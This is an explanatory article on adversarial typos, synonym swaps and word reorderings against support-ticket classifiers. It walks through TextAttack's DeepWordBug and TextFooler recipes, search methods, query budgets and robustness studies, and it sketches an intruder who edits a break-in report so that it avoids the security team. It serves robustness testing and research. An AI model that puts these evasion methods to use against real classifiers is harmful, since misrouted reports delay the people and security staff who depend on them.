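# Adversarial typos, word substitutions and reorderings against text classifiers that sort support tickets

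## Ticket classifiers and adversarial edits: what the terms mean

A ticket classifier is a model that assigns a support request to one of a fixed set of categories, such as billing, hardware or account access, often to route it to a team. An adversarial edit is a small change to the wording of the request (a dropped letter, a near-synonym, a new word order) that makes the classifier choose another category, although a person would still file the request under the original one. By 2004 researchers had shown how to get messages past the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a general method for constructing adversarial inputs.

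### One ticket, from text to team

Suppose an employee writes "password reset fails on new laptop". The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are whole words in some designs and pieces of words in others. It converts the tokens into numbers, computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and outputs the category with the highest score. The service can then send the ticket straight to a team if that score is above a threshold, and let a person decide if it is below. Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann argue for this arrangement in *From POC to production*, for a banking support router with 78 possible destinations.

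The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong route is than a human review. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, assigned a penalty of zero to a correct automatic route, one to human review and five to a wrong route. Automatic routing is then the better choice when 5 × (1 − p) is at most 1, where p is the chance that the category is right, so p has to be at least 0.80. But on a public set of 47,837 IT tickets in eight categories, the best threshold for a simple word-count model was 0.60, because the model was right more often than its scores suggested. It correctly classified about 85% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.70. With that threshold, the share of tickets going to the wrong team fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and the model still routed 70.5% of tickets on its own. However, Gupta tuned the threshold on ordinary tickets, and the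 model's scores may be useless for tickets that somebody has edited to raise them.

### Three designs

The simplest design counts words. It keeps a list of the words in its training tickets and describes a new ticket by how often each listed word occurs, usually giving rare words more weight than common ones (TF-IDF). A linear model has a weight for every word in every category and, for each category, adds up the weights of the words in the ticket. It converts the sum s_c for category c into a score using p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_k), where k runs over all the categories, so the scores add up to 1.

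A toy version with two categories and invented weights shows what one letter can do. For "access", let "password" count 2.0, "reset" 0.8 and "laptop" −0.2. For "hardware", let them count 0, 0.1 and 1.5, and let the other words count nothing. The sums are 2.6 and 1.6, so the model picks access with a score of 0.73. Now the employee types "pasword". A model of this type ignores any word that did not occur in its training texts, as scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a documentation page of a widely used Python library, explains. Access drops to 0.6, hardware stays at 1.6, and the model picks hardware, again with 0.73. The wrong answer clears a threshold of 0.60 as easily as the right one did. (In practice a misspelling as common as "pasword" may well be on the list with a weight of its own. A rarer one will not be.)

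To make a fine-tuned encoder, a company takes a neural network already trained on general text, such as Google's BERT, and trains it further on its own labelled tickets. Gupta fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 33,486 tickets. These encoders process subword tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer, the program that splits the words, finds the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remainder. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020), it splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s". Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and training gives similar embeddings to words used in similar ways. The network's layers then adjust each token's numbers according to the surrounding tokens and their positions, and a last layer computes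 the category scores.

A prompted large language model needs no training on tickets. Gupta's prompt contained the category names, the ticket and a request for a category and a confidence figure. A longer version added three example tickets per category. The model writes the confidence figure as text, and it can be useless as a score. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave a confidence of 1.000 on all 1,000 test tickets and was right on 46% of them, so no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

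### What a deleted letter does

*CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of "backhand" misspelled as "bachand". A word-count model that doesn't have "bachand" in its vocabulary ignores the word when it classifies the ticket. BERT can represent any ordinary string using smaller pieces, so it still processes the word, but the tokens change from "back" and "hand" to "b", "ach" and "and", whose embeddings have little to do with the original word. When Ma and colleagues deleted a random letter from the nouns in a set of news texts, about 78% of the nouns broke into completely different subword tokens.

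Large language models have the same trouble in principle. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examines a model that represents "development" as one token but the misspelling "develoment" as three ("de", "vel" and "oment"). *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that use small pieces throughout, because one wrong character is enough to split a familiar word.

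Designers can make a word-count model less sensitive to typos by counting short runs of characters instead of words. The word "backhand" has eight three-character runs, counting the space at either end, and five of them remain when the k is dropped. Tuggener and colleagues used runs of three to five characters in their banking router.

A typo does not necessarily change the category a classifier assigns. The other words in the ticket may be enough to determine it, and an encoder can use the context around a misspelled word. Finding out how often typos do change the category requires experiments.

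### The formal definition, and why people have to judge

Write F for the classifier, x for the original ticket and x′ for the edited one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, call x′ a valid adversarial example when

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures how alike the two texts are on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is the least likeness the definition allows. The original category should also be right to begin with. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the documentation of an open-source library for such attacks, specifies that the library skips texts the model already gets wrong.

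The inequality is useful only if Sim measures similarity of meaning well. One common choice for Sim is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is (u · v) / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Programs can compute embeddings for whole texts as well as for words. But words used in similar ways can differ in meaning. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that ordinary word embeddings place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" near each other. An edit that turns "please enable my account" into "please disable my account" could therefore score well on Sim, even though a classifier would be right to change its answer.

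This difficulty is smaller for images, because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to see. TextAttack's page shows the standard demonstration, a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a change no viewer can detect. Text is made of discrete characters, so a reader can see when one has changed. The exceptions are encoding tricks, such as inserting a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. Roth and colleagues list several of these tricks, and a service can strip such characters out before the text reaches the model. For every other edit, only people can test the claim that "a person would still give it the original category".

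Jin and colleagues add three requirements to the formula: human readers should assign the same category as before, find the same meaning, and find the text natural and grammatical. They criticize misspelling attacks as unnatural. That objection seems weaker for support tickets than for news articles, since hurried messages with typos are common, and Roth and colleagues likewise see little point in a grammar check for tweets or forum posts. For routing, the most important requirement is that readers assign the same category. A clumsily worded ticket that everyone would send to the access team is still an adversarial example if the model sends it to hardware.

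### Edits, aims and access

Which edits can work depends partly on the design, as the example ticket shows.

| Edit | Edited ticket | Effect on a count of single words | Effect on an encoder's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | "pasword reset fails on new laptop" | a known word may drop out | different subword tokens |
| Words | "password reset fails on new notebook" | one word replaces another | a different token, often with a nearby embedding |
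| Word order | "on new laptop password reset fails" | none | the same tokens in new positions |

The last row shows no effect because a model that counts single words discards their order, so reordering them cannot change its output at all. In scikit-learn's example, "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" yield identical counts. A model that also counts pairs of neighbouring words, as Gupta's word-count model did, keeps some of the order and is therefore somewhat vulnerable to reordering.

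Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the ticket lands in any wrong category, while a targeted attack must get it into a specific one the attacker has chosen. With only two categories, there is no difference. With eight, or 78, targeted attacks are generally harder, so a high success rate for untargeted attacks is weak evidence that someone could steer a ticket into the urgent queue.

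Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With full access, which NIST calls white-box, the attacker can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes would move the scores most. With score access, the attacker submits texts and sees the model's probability for each category; Jin and colleagues assume this level. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the category the model chose. Each submitted text is a query, and according to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

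A researcher can easily run hundreds of queries against a classifier, but a customer would have to submit each one as a ticket. Hundreds of near-identical tickets from one account would be easy to notice, and the sender may learn only which team replied, perhaps a day later. An outsider could instead train a substitute model, find edits that fool it, and submit only those, hoping they also fool the real classifier.

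### Counting success

Suppose a tester has 100 tickets, and the classifier gets 85 of them right before any editing. The tester attacks only those 85, and the attack finds an edit that changes the assigned category for 51 of them. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips, here 51/85, or 60%. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to flip, here 34/100, or 34%. Either figure follows from the other once the original accuracy is known: 0.85 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.34.

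Both figures depend on how strict the attack's rules are. An attack that may change half the words of a ticket will flip more tickets than one that may change a single letter, so Roth and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across attacks with different constraints. Neither figure shows how many of the 51 edited tickets a person would still file as before, or how many would clear the confidence threshold. If 20 fell below it, they would go to human review, and the attack would have misrouted 31 tickets rather than 51.

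### Who would send such a ticket, and what it costs

A customer might use a targeted attack to have a routine request treated as urgent, though it would be easier to say in the ticket that the matter is urgent. An intruder who controls an employee's mailbox might alter a report of the break-in before it is sent, so that it goes to any team except security. An untargeted attack is enough for that. A tester working for the service wants to find the weak points before anyone else does, and can have full access.

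Evidence from phishing detection, a related field, suggests that real attackers seldom use elaborate searches. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images rather than optimisation.

A misroute usually causes delay and repeated work, because the wrong team has to open the ticket, recognise the mistake and pass it on before anyone starts on the problem. The service may then miss its promised response time. Gupta treats a wrong route as worse than human review because the ticket will still need that review, only later. An edit can also do damage without changing the category, by pushing the score below the threshold and adding to the reviewers' queue. A request that gains undeserved priority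 delays the ones behind it.

Mistakes in the other direction are worse. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) includes a scoring guide for ticket-priority predictions that labels ranking a truly urgent issue too low a "dangerous" error and deducts up to ten extra points out of 100 for it. Gupta's five-to-one ratio between a wrong route and a review is an illustrative assumption about the average ticket. It is probably far too low for a security report that sits in the hardware queue while an intruder is still inside the network.

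## How TextAttack builds and searches for an adversarial ticket

TextAttack is a Python library that takes a classifier and a set of labelled texts and searches for edits that change the classifier's answers. It also has tools for training models. John Morris, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the University of Virginia and MIT published it in 2020. The current version, 0.3.11, dates from August 2026, and the developers still describe the library as "alpha". According to its documentation, TextAttack includes 24 attacks from the research literature, which the developers rebuilt from a shared set of parts. Each attack is called an attack recipe, and a tester can run it unchanged or replace a single part.

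### The four parts

Every attack in the library has a transformation, a list of constraints, a goal function and a search method.

The transformation takes a text and returns a list of edited versions. Given "password reset fails", a letter transformation might return "pasword reset fails" and "password reste fails". A constraint is a rule that an edit must satisfy, such as a maximum number of changed letters. It takes the current text and the list of edited versions, and returns true or false for each version. The goal function submits a text to the attacked model, decides whether the attack has succeeded, and gives the text a score for how close it came. For an untargeted attack, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define that score as

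score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where F_y(x′) is the model's probability for the correct category y. The score rises as the model becomes less confident in the right answer, and the attack succeeds once some other category comes out on top.

The search method starts from the goal function's result for the original ticket and requests edited versions. TextAttack runs the transformation and drops every version that breaks a constraint, so those versions use no queries. The search method then scores the rest with the goal function and uses the scores to choose which text to edit next. This repeats until an edit succeeds or there is nothing left to try. A tester can also limit the number of queries, which is unlimited by default.

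TextAttack's components pass each other an object that holds both the list of words and the original string with its punctuation, so replacing "charge" in "a duplicate charge, please refund it" leaves the comma in place.

### Connecting a classifier and a file of tickets

To attack a model of their own, testers write two short Python files. One defines the variables `model`, which returns the category scores, and `tokenizer`, which converts a string into the numbers that the model reads. The other contains the tickets as a list of pairs, each with a text and the number of its correct category. A single command then runs the attack:

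`textattack attack --recipe deepwordbug --model-from-file my_model.py --dataset-from-file my_tickets.py --num-examples 100`

If the classifier runs behind a web service, there is no tokenizer to load, but the tester can write a small wrapper that accepts a list of texts, submits them to the service, and returns one row of scores per text with one column per category. The category numbers in the ticket file have to match the order of those columns. If Billing is column 0 in the model but category 2 in the file, the library will treat correctly routed billing tickets as errors and skip them.

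Rounded scores can also make the search compare numbers on two different scales. TextAttack's *classification goal function* checks that each row of scores adds up to 1, with a tolerance of one millionth. If any row in a batch fails, it puts the whole batch through softmax, the exponential formula that turns a linear model's sums into scores. For example, a service that rounds to two decimals might return 0.81, 0.11 and 0.07. These add up to 0.99, so the library converts them again and the 0.81 becomes 0.51. In another batch from the same service, every row may add up to 1, and the library then leaves the scores unchanged. A wrapper can prevent this mismatch by dividing each row by its sum before returning it.

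Some services return only the chosen category. A wrapper could represent this as a 1 for that category and a 0 for the others, but then every edit that fails to change the category gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. TextAttack has a separate goal function for these services, used to find the wrongly classified text most similar to the original.

### Greedy search with a word ranking

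Trying every combination of edits is impractical. Yoo and colleagues point out that if the attack may change W words in a ticket, and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 edited tickets. Five words with 50 replacements each give 345,025,250 edited tickets.

Both recipes below use greedy search with word importance ranking, which changes one word at a time and never goes back:

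1. Query the model with the original ticket, and skip the ticket if the model already gets it wrong.
2. Rank the words by how much the model relies on them.
3. Generate replacements for the highest-ranked word and discard those that break a constraint.
4. Query the model with each remaining candidate. Keep the one that lowers the correct category's score most, provided that it lowers it at all.
5. Stop if the category has changed. Otherwise return to step 3 with the next word, leaving the earlier edits in place.

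The attack fails if it tries every editable word without changing the classifier's prediction. With five editable words and 50 replacements for each, it needs at most 1 + 5 + 250 = 256 queries.

For the ranking, Jin and colleagues delete each word in turn and measure the fall in the correct category's score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w),

where X is the ticket, Y its correct category, and X∖w the ticket without the word w. If the deletion alone makes the model choose another category Ȳ, they also add the rise in that category's score, F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X). This moves words whose removal is enough to flip the ticket towards the front. The ranking code in TextAttack leaves this extra term out and sorts by the goal function's score alone, so it may take the words in a different order from the original algorithm.

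Other attacks replace the word with a placeholder. Unlike deletion, this doesn't shift every later word forward by one position. By default, TextAttack uses a placeholder for an unknown word. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses the mask placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during training. It measures the fall in the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, and then attacks only a fixed percentage of the top-ranked words.

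All of these rankings take one query per word. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, the ranking has used fewer queries since version 0.3.7 when a rule excludes some words in advance. For very long tickets, such as those that include a whole email thread, the current TextAttack can be set to consider only the first N words.

The search ranks the words only once, on the unedited ticket, so it can underrate words that matter in combination. Suppose either "invoice" or "charge" is enough to make the model choose Billing. Deleting one of them barely lowers the Billing score, so both rank low, even though changing both would change the model's choice.

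This search method also accepts only transformations that replace or delete single words. An attack that reorders words has to use a different one.

### The DeepWordBug recipe

DeepWordBug misspells important words. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed it for neural networks that take whole words from a fixed dictionary as input. These networks represent every word outside the dictionary with the same "unknown" embedding, so a misspelled word and the placeholder have the same effect, and the placeholder ranking predicts a typo's effect exactly. For an encoder that uses subword tokens, the ranking is only an estimate.

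The transformation in the TextAttack recipe uses four edits, which swap two adjacent letters, substitute a random letter, delete a letter or insert one. Gao and colleagues illustrate these by changing "Computer" to "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" and "Comnputer". The recipe tries one random version of each edit, so every word has up to four candidates. These are a small sample of the possible edits, since the word "invoice" alone allows 175 different substitutions of a lower-case letter. A second run may therefore succeed where the first one failed.

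The attack may not change the same word twice or change stopwords, which are common words such as "my" and "it". The edited ticket must also stay within an edit distance (Levenshtein distance) of 30 from the original. This is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so a swap of two neighbouring letters counts as two. Because each word can change only once, an attack has to alter at least 15 words to reach the limit. The limit therefore has practically no effect on a one-sentence ticket.

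No constraint concerns meaning. A random substitution can turn "charge" into "change", which is a different English word, and the recipe would accept it.

The last two lines set an untargeted goal and greedy search with the default placeholder ranking. In the original experiments, Gao and colleagues used only the substitution edit and ranked words differently. They added how much the score changes when a word joins the text before it to how much it changes when the word joins the text after it. TextAttack's recipe can be limited to substitutions, but by default it uses the best of all four edits. Running the recipe therefore does not repeat the published experiment.

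### The invoice ticket

Suppose a classifier with three categories scores the ticket "My invoice shows a duplicate charge, please refund it" as Billing 0.81, Technical 0.11 and Account 0.08. All the scores in this example are invented.

Suppose the stopword list contains "my", "a" and "it" but not "please". Six words remain: "invoice", "shows", "duplicate", "charge", "please" and "refund". The example ranks them by deletion to keep the arithmetic simple, which takes as many queries as using the placeholder. Deleting "invoice" lowers Billing to 0.52, deleting "charge" lowers it to 0.60, and deleting "refund" lowers it to 0.66. Their importance scores are therefore 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15, and the other three words score lower.

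The attack starts with "invoice" and queries the model with four misspellings. The best is "invioce", but Billing still scores 0.55 and Technical 0.31. The attack keeps this typo and tries four misspellings of "charge". With "chrge", Technical scores higher than Billing.

| Step | Billing | Technical | Account | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Ranking of six words | | | | 7 |
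| "invioce", best of four | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 11 |
| "invioce" and "chrge", best of four | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 15 |

After 15 queries, the result is "My invioce shows a duplicate chrge, please refund it", which anyone on the billing team could still read. Its edit distance from the original is 3, two for the swap and one for the deletion.

TextAttack would record this as a success, but a real service might not misroute the ticket. Technical was the top category with a score of only 0.46, which is below both thresholds in Gupta's study (0.60 and 0.80), so the ticket would go to a person. TextAttack's untargeted goal has an optional setting that requires the correct category's score to fall below a chosen value, but it doesn't require any wrong category to score highly. A tester who wants to count confident misroutes has to write a goal function that requires a wrong category to score above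 the service's threshold. The attack on the invoice ticket would then continue with "refund".

### The TextFooler recipe

TextFooler, introduced by Jin and colleagues, replaces words with near-synonyms. For each word, the TextAttack recipe generates up to 50 candidates, which are the word's nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. This is a word embedding adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" apart.

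The recipe then filters the candidates. As in DeepWordBug, the attack can't change the same word twice. TextFooler has its own, longer stopword list, which prevents the attack from changing "please" or the negations "not", "no" and "cannot". Verbs that reverse a request, such as "enable", are not on the list.

Each replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the word it replaces. Jin and colleagues give the threshold as 0.7 in their paper, but TextAttack's developers write in a recipe comment that the released code and some test results point to 0.5. The lower threshold is considerably looser, allowing an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two embeddings instead of about 46.

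Even a much stricter threshold allows strange replacements. TextAttack's project page shows output from a related tool that requires a similarity of at least 0.8. In one sentence the tool changed "the rings" to "the piercings", and in another it changed "What I cannot create" to "What I notable create". TextFooler's stopword list would have blocked the change to "cannot" but not the change to "rings".

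The next filter checks the part of speech. The paper describes the requirement as "same part of speech", but the recipe also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

The final filter compares whole passages. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that converts a passage into an embedding, and calculates the angle θ between the embeddings before and after the edit. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians, so it runs from 1 for identical directions down to 0 for opposite ones. According to another comment in the recipe, the original code omitted the division by π and required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5. This allows angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. To admit the same edits with the correct formula, the threshold has to be

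1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.8408.

The number in the recipe is therefore no stricter than the original 0.5. A tester who used 0.5 in the corrected formula would allow angles up to 90 degrees and disable most of the check.

Two other settings weaken this filter for support tickets. The filter compares stretches of 15 words, and the recipe skips it for any shorter text, so it never checks edits to the nine-word invoice ticket. In longer tickets, the filter compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so every step can pass while the text drifts further from what the customer wrote.

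The recipe ends with an untargeted goal and greedy search that ranks words by deletion.

### The invoice ticket with synonyms

TextFooler can edit only five words in the invoice ticket because it treats "please" as a stopword. The ranking from the earlier example still holds, with "invoice" first.

Suppose 12 of the 50 neighbours of "invoice" pass the word-similarity and part-of-speech filters. The attack queries all 12 and keeps "receipt", which lowers Billing to 0.63. It then tries the nine candidates that survive for "charge". One of them is "load", a near-synonym when the subject is electricity. With "load", the model gives Technical 0.47 and Billing 0.38. (These figures and candidates are invented as well.) The edited ticket reads "My receipt shows a duplicate load, please refund it". The attack used 1 + 5 + 12 + 9 = 27 queries.

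If several candidates had changed the ticket's predicted label at this point, Jin and colleagues' algorithm would have chosen the one with the highest sentence similarity to the original, even if another had lowered the Billing score further.

The misspelled ticket looks careless but keeps its meaning. The other ticket is spelled correctly, but "duplicate load" makes little sense on a receipt, and a reader has to rely on "refund" to work out what the customer wants. An ordinary word embedding can lead the attack to replace "charge" with "load" because it has a single list of numbers for "charge" and cannot separate the financial sense from the electrical one.

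### Other ways to search

Greedy search can also run without the ranking, trying every edit on every word in each round and keeping the best one. For the letter edits on the invoice ticket, this takes 24 queries in the first round (six words with four candidates each) and 20 in the second. With one query for the original ticket, the total is 45, compared with 15 for the ranked search. The number of queries grows with the square of the ticket's length, because a longer ticket has more words to try in each round and may need more rounds.

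Beam search keeps several partly edited tickets after each round instead of one. With a width of 8, the default in TextAttack, it would carry the eight best tickets into the second round and try 20 further edits on each, for up to 185 queries in total. The extra queries can help when the best first edit doesn't lead to a successful attack.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited tickets, 60 by default, and runs for up to 20 generations. In each generation, it picks a random word in each ticket and applies the best replacement. It then combines pairs of tickets, preferring those with better scores, so a child may take "receipt" from one parent and "load" from the other. Particle-swarm optimisation also keeps 60 tickets. It changes each one at random, then mixes it with its own best version so far and the best version of any ticket.

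Yoo and colleagues compared these methods on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They used Yelp reviews, short movie reviews, and sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset. They kept the transformation and constraints fixed while changing the search method. The following results are for BERT, with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

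| Search method | Movie reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked with a placeholder | 55.6% | 40 | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy without ranking | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
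| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The ranking raised the success rate on the movie reviews by only about two percentage points over a random order, and it took 16 more queries. It helped much more in some other tests. On the Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, ranking raised the success rate from 72.3% to 92.3%.

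The genetic algorithm is hard to recommend because it made more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and word source, and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm was the strongest method on Yelp reviews, but across the benchmark it needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search (leaving out one extreme case) for a success rate only 1.2% higher. Beam search also changed the smallest share of words.

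Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for texts longer than a few sentences. Beam search seems the better choice for a tester who can run a few hundred queries per short ticket. When only a small number of queries was allowed, ranked greedy search did better than beam search on both sets of reviews. But it still averaged 40 queries on the movie reviews, which is a lot for an outsider who has to send each one as a ticket.

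### Why success rates from different recipes don't compare

Suppose a tester runs both recipes on the same classifier, and DeepWordBug flips 60% of the tickets while TextFooler flips 40%. The difference could come from the recipes' rules alone, because DeepWordBug's edit limit excludes nothing on short tickets, while TextFooler's filters may remove most of its candidates. These results therefore don't establish that the classifier is more vulnerable to typos than to synonyms.

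A single threshold can decide whether the attack on the invoice ticket succeeds. Suppose "load" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to "charge". The recipe's minimum of 0.5 allows the substitution, and the classifier changes the ticket's label. With the paper's minimum of 0.7, the filter removes "load", and the attack on the same classifier fails unless another edit works.

In their benchmark, Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on the Yelp reviews with the same ranked search and three different sets of possible edits. The success rate was 33.2% with neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding, 55.3% with WordNet synonyms and 92.3% with HowNet substitutes, a spread of 59 percentage points. The constraints differed too, as only the embedding attack had a minimum word similarity. In the table above, changing only the search method moved the Yelp success rate by 21 points, and the search with the highest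 rate used about 245 times as many queries as the one with the lowest.

Published comparisons have pitted attacks with different filters against each other. Yoo and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues did this when they compared TextFooler with an earlier genetic attack. TextFooler checked its edits with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model to check whether a word fitted its context. A higher success rate could therefore have come from a better search, better replacements or looser filters. For the same reason, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing attack recipes as they stand.

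To compare the robustness of two ticket classifiers, a tester can run the same recipe on both with the same settings and tickets. To compare two search methods, the tester has to keep the transformation and constraints fixed. Each comparison should also use a single version of TextAttack. According to its release notes, updates have changed one recipe's default parameters, revised another recipe to match its paper, and fixed a bug that made the reported average number of queries too low.

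## Experiments with random typos and shuffled words

TextAttack's recipes use the classifier's scores to choose each edit. Other researchers make their edits at random or from a fixed list, without looking at the scores, to find out what happens when an ordinary customer types badly. An attacker can do far more damage with the same edits. Suppose a random typo changes a ticket's category 2% of the time. A customer who makes one typo then has a 2% chance of reaching the wrong team. An attacker who can try 50 typos in private, and sends one that works, succeeds with probability

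1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

if every typo is an independent draw with the same chance on every ticket. In practice some tickets withstand almost any typo and others flip easily, so the true figure would be lower.

Most of these experiments measure the loss of accuracy. This is a net figure, because random edits also correct some of the model's mistakes.

### BERT with noisy training and test data

Kumar and colleagues were building a WhatsApp chatbot to screen candidates for blue-collar jobs, and the candidates' answers contained many typos. To simulate these, they replaced a fixed percentage of the characters in every text, chosen at random, with neighbouring keys, so "d" could become "e", "s", "x", "c", "f" or "r". They made nine noisy copies of each dataset and fine-tuned BERT on each copy. Two of the datasets are for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. IMDB has whole reviews, and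 SST-2 mostly has single sentences. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive texts it finds. The second column shows how many five-letter words would contain at least one typo, by calculation.

| Characters replaced | Five-letter words affected | F1 on IMDB | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
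| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 7.5% | 32% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 49% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 17.5% | 62% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 22.5% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The percentages are of characters, so the share of misspelled words can be much higher. At 22.5%, about ten of the invoice ticket's 44 letters are changed. Few customers misspell half their words, so the first three rows are the most relevant to a help desk.

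Kumar and colleagues added the noise before splitting each dataset into training and test texts, so every model trained on text as noisy as its test text. The results therefore apply to a service whose old tickets contain as many typos as its new ones, and they don't show how typos affect a model trained on clean text. The paper also reports only one score per noise level, with no range across repeated runs.

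Performance fell more on the long reviews than on the single sentences, which is odd because a long review has more undamaged words for the classifier to use. One possible reason is that BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Typos split words into more tokens, so less of a long review fits.

### Misspelled requests

*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) tests typos in user requests, which are a closer match to support tickets. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on clean requests, such as "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", and then misspelled 15% of the words in the test requests using a public collection of real human errors. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.3% on ATIS, a set of air-travel enquiries with 20 categories, and from 99.0% to 98.7% on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven categories.

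These losses are much smaller than the ones in the table, and much of the difference comes from the amount of noise. Misspelling 15% of words is roughly the same as replacing 3% of characters, and replacing 2.5% of characters lowered the SST-2 score by only three points.

Other fixed edits did much more harm than misspellings. BERT's accuracy was 76.8% when staff reworded the ATIS requests with synonyms, and 72.2% when the researchers put every request in capital letters. The researchers had used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, and most of the training text was lowercase. A model that always answered "flight" would have scored 70.8%, according to a count of the same test set in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026).

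The length of the text also matters. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sentence encoders, networks trained to produce one embedding for a whole text. They then replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys or shuffled all the words. The accuracy figures below are for MPNet, one of the two encoders.

| Dataset | Average length | Clean | Typos | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
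| TREC (questions by type) | 10 words | 96.6% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Emotion (tweets by feeling) | 19 words | 93.3% | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 235 words | 93.8% | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| BBC News (articles by topic) | 421 words | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The typos lowered scores by 17 or 18 points on the short texts but barely lowered them on the news articles. Chavan and colleagues give the typo rate as 5% of words in one place and 5% of characters in another, which would be several times as much noise, so their losses are hard to compare with other results. The difference between short and long texts is still useful, because a one-line ticket is much more like a TREC question than a news article.

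### The Minot State test

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT as a spam filter on a public collection of text messages. It classified 98.75% of the 558 test messages correctly, but only 71 of these were spam, so a filter that let everything through would have scored 87%. They then applied a fixed series of edits to some of the spam messages, replacing letters with digits (as in "netw0rk cust0mer"), adding stray spaces, and appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." No message's classification changed from spam to legitimate.

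The sample was too small to show that the filter is robust. Hummel and colleagues write that they edited "a small set" of spam messages but don't give the number. They discuss a fifth example, so there were at least five, but the filter missed that one even before it was edited. If there were only five, the edits could have changed the filter's decision on at most four. Even if these edits flipped half of all spam, the filter would still catch all of four randomly chosen messages one time in 16.

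The fifth message's spam probability moved in the opposite direction, rising from near 0 to near 1 after the digit substitutions. Digits inside words are common in spam, so the edits may have added evidence of spam that the original lacked. Most ticket classifiers have no category associated with odd spelling, which is another reason not to apply this result to support tickets.

### Typos and newer models

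Random letter changes are a poor imitation of human typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that adds typos mostly from neighbouring keys, puts more of them in long words, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. English readers judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 when the program did not use the keyboard layout. The 18 open language models in the study also performed better with the human-like typos. Tests that use random letters may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary customers' typos.

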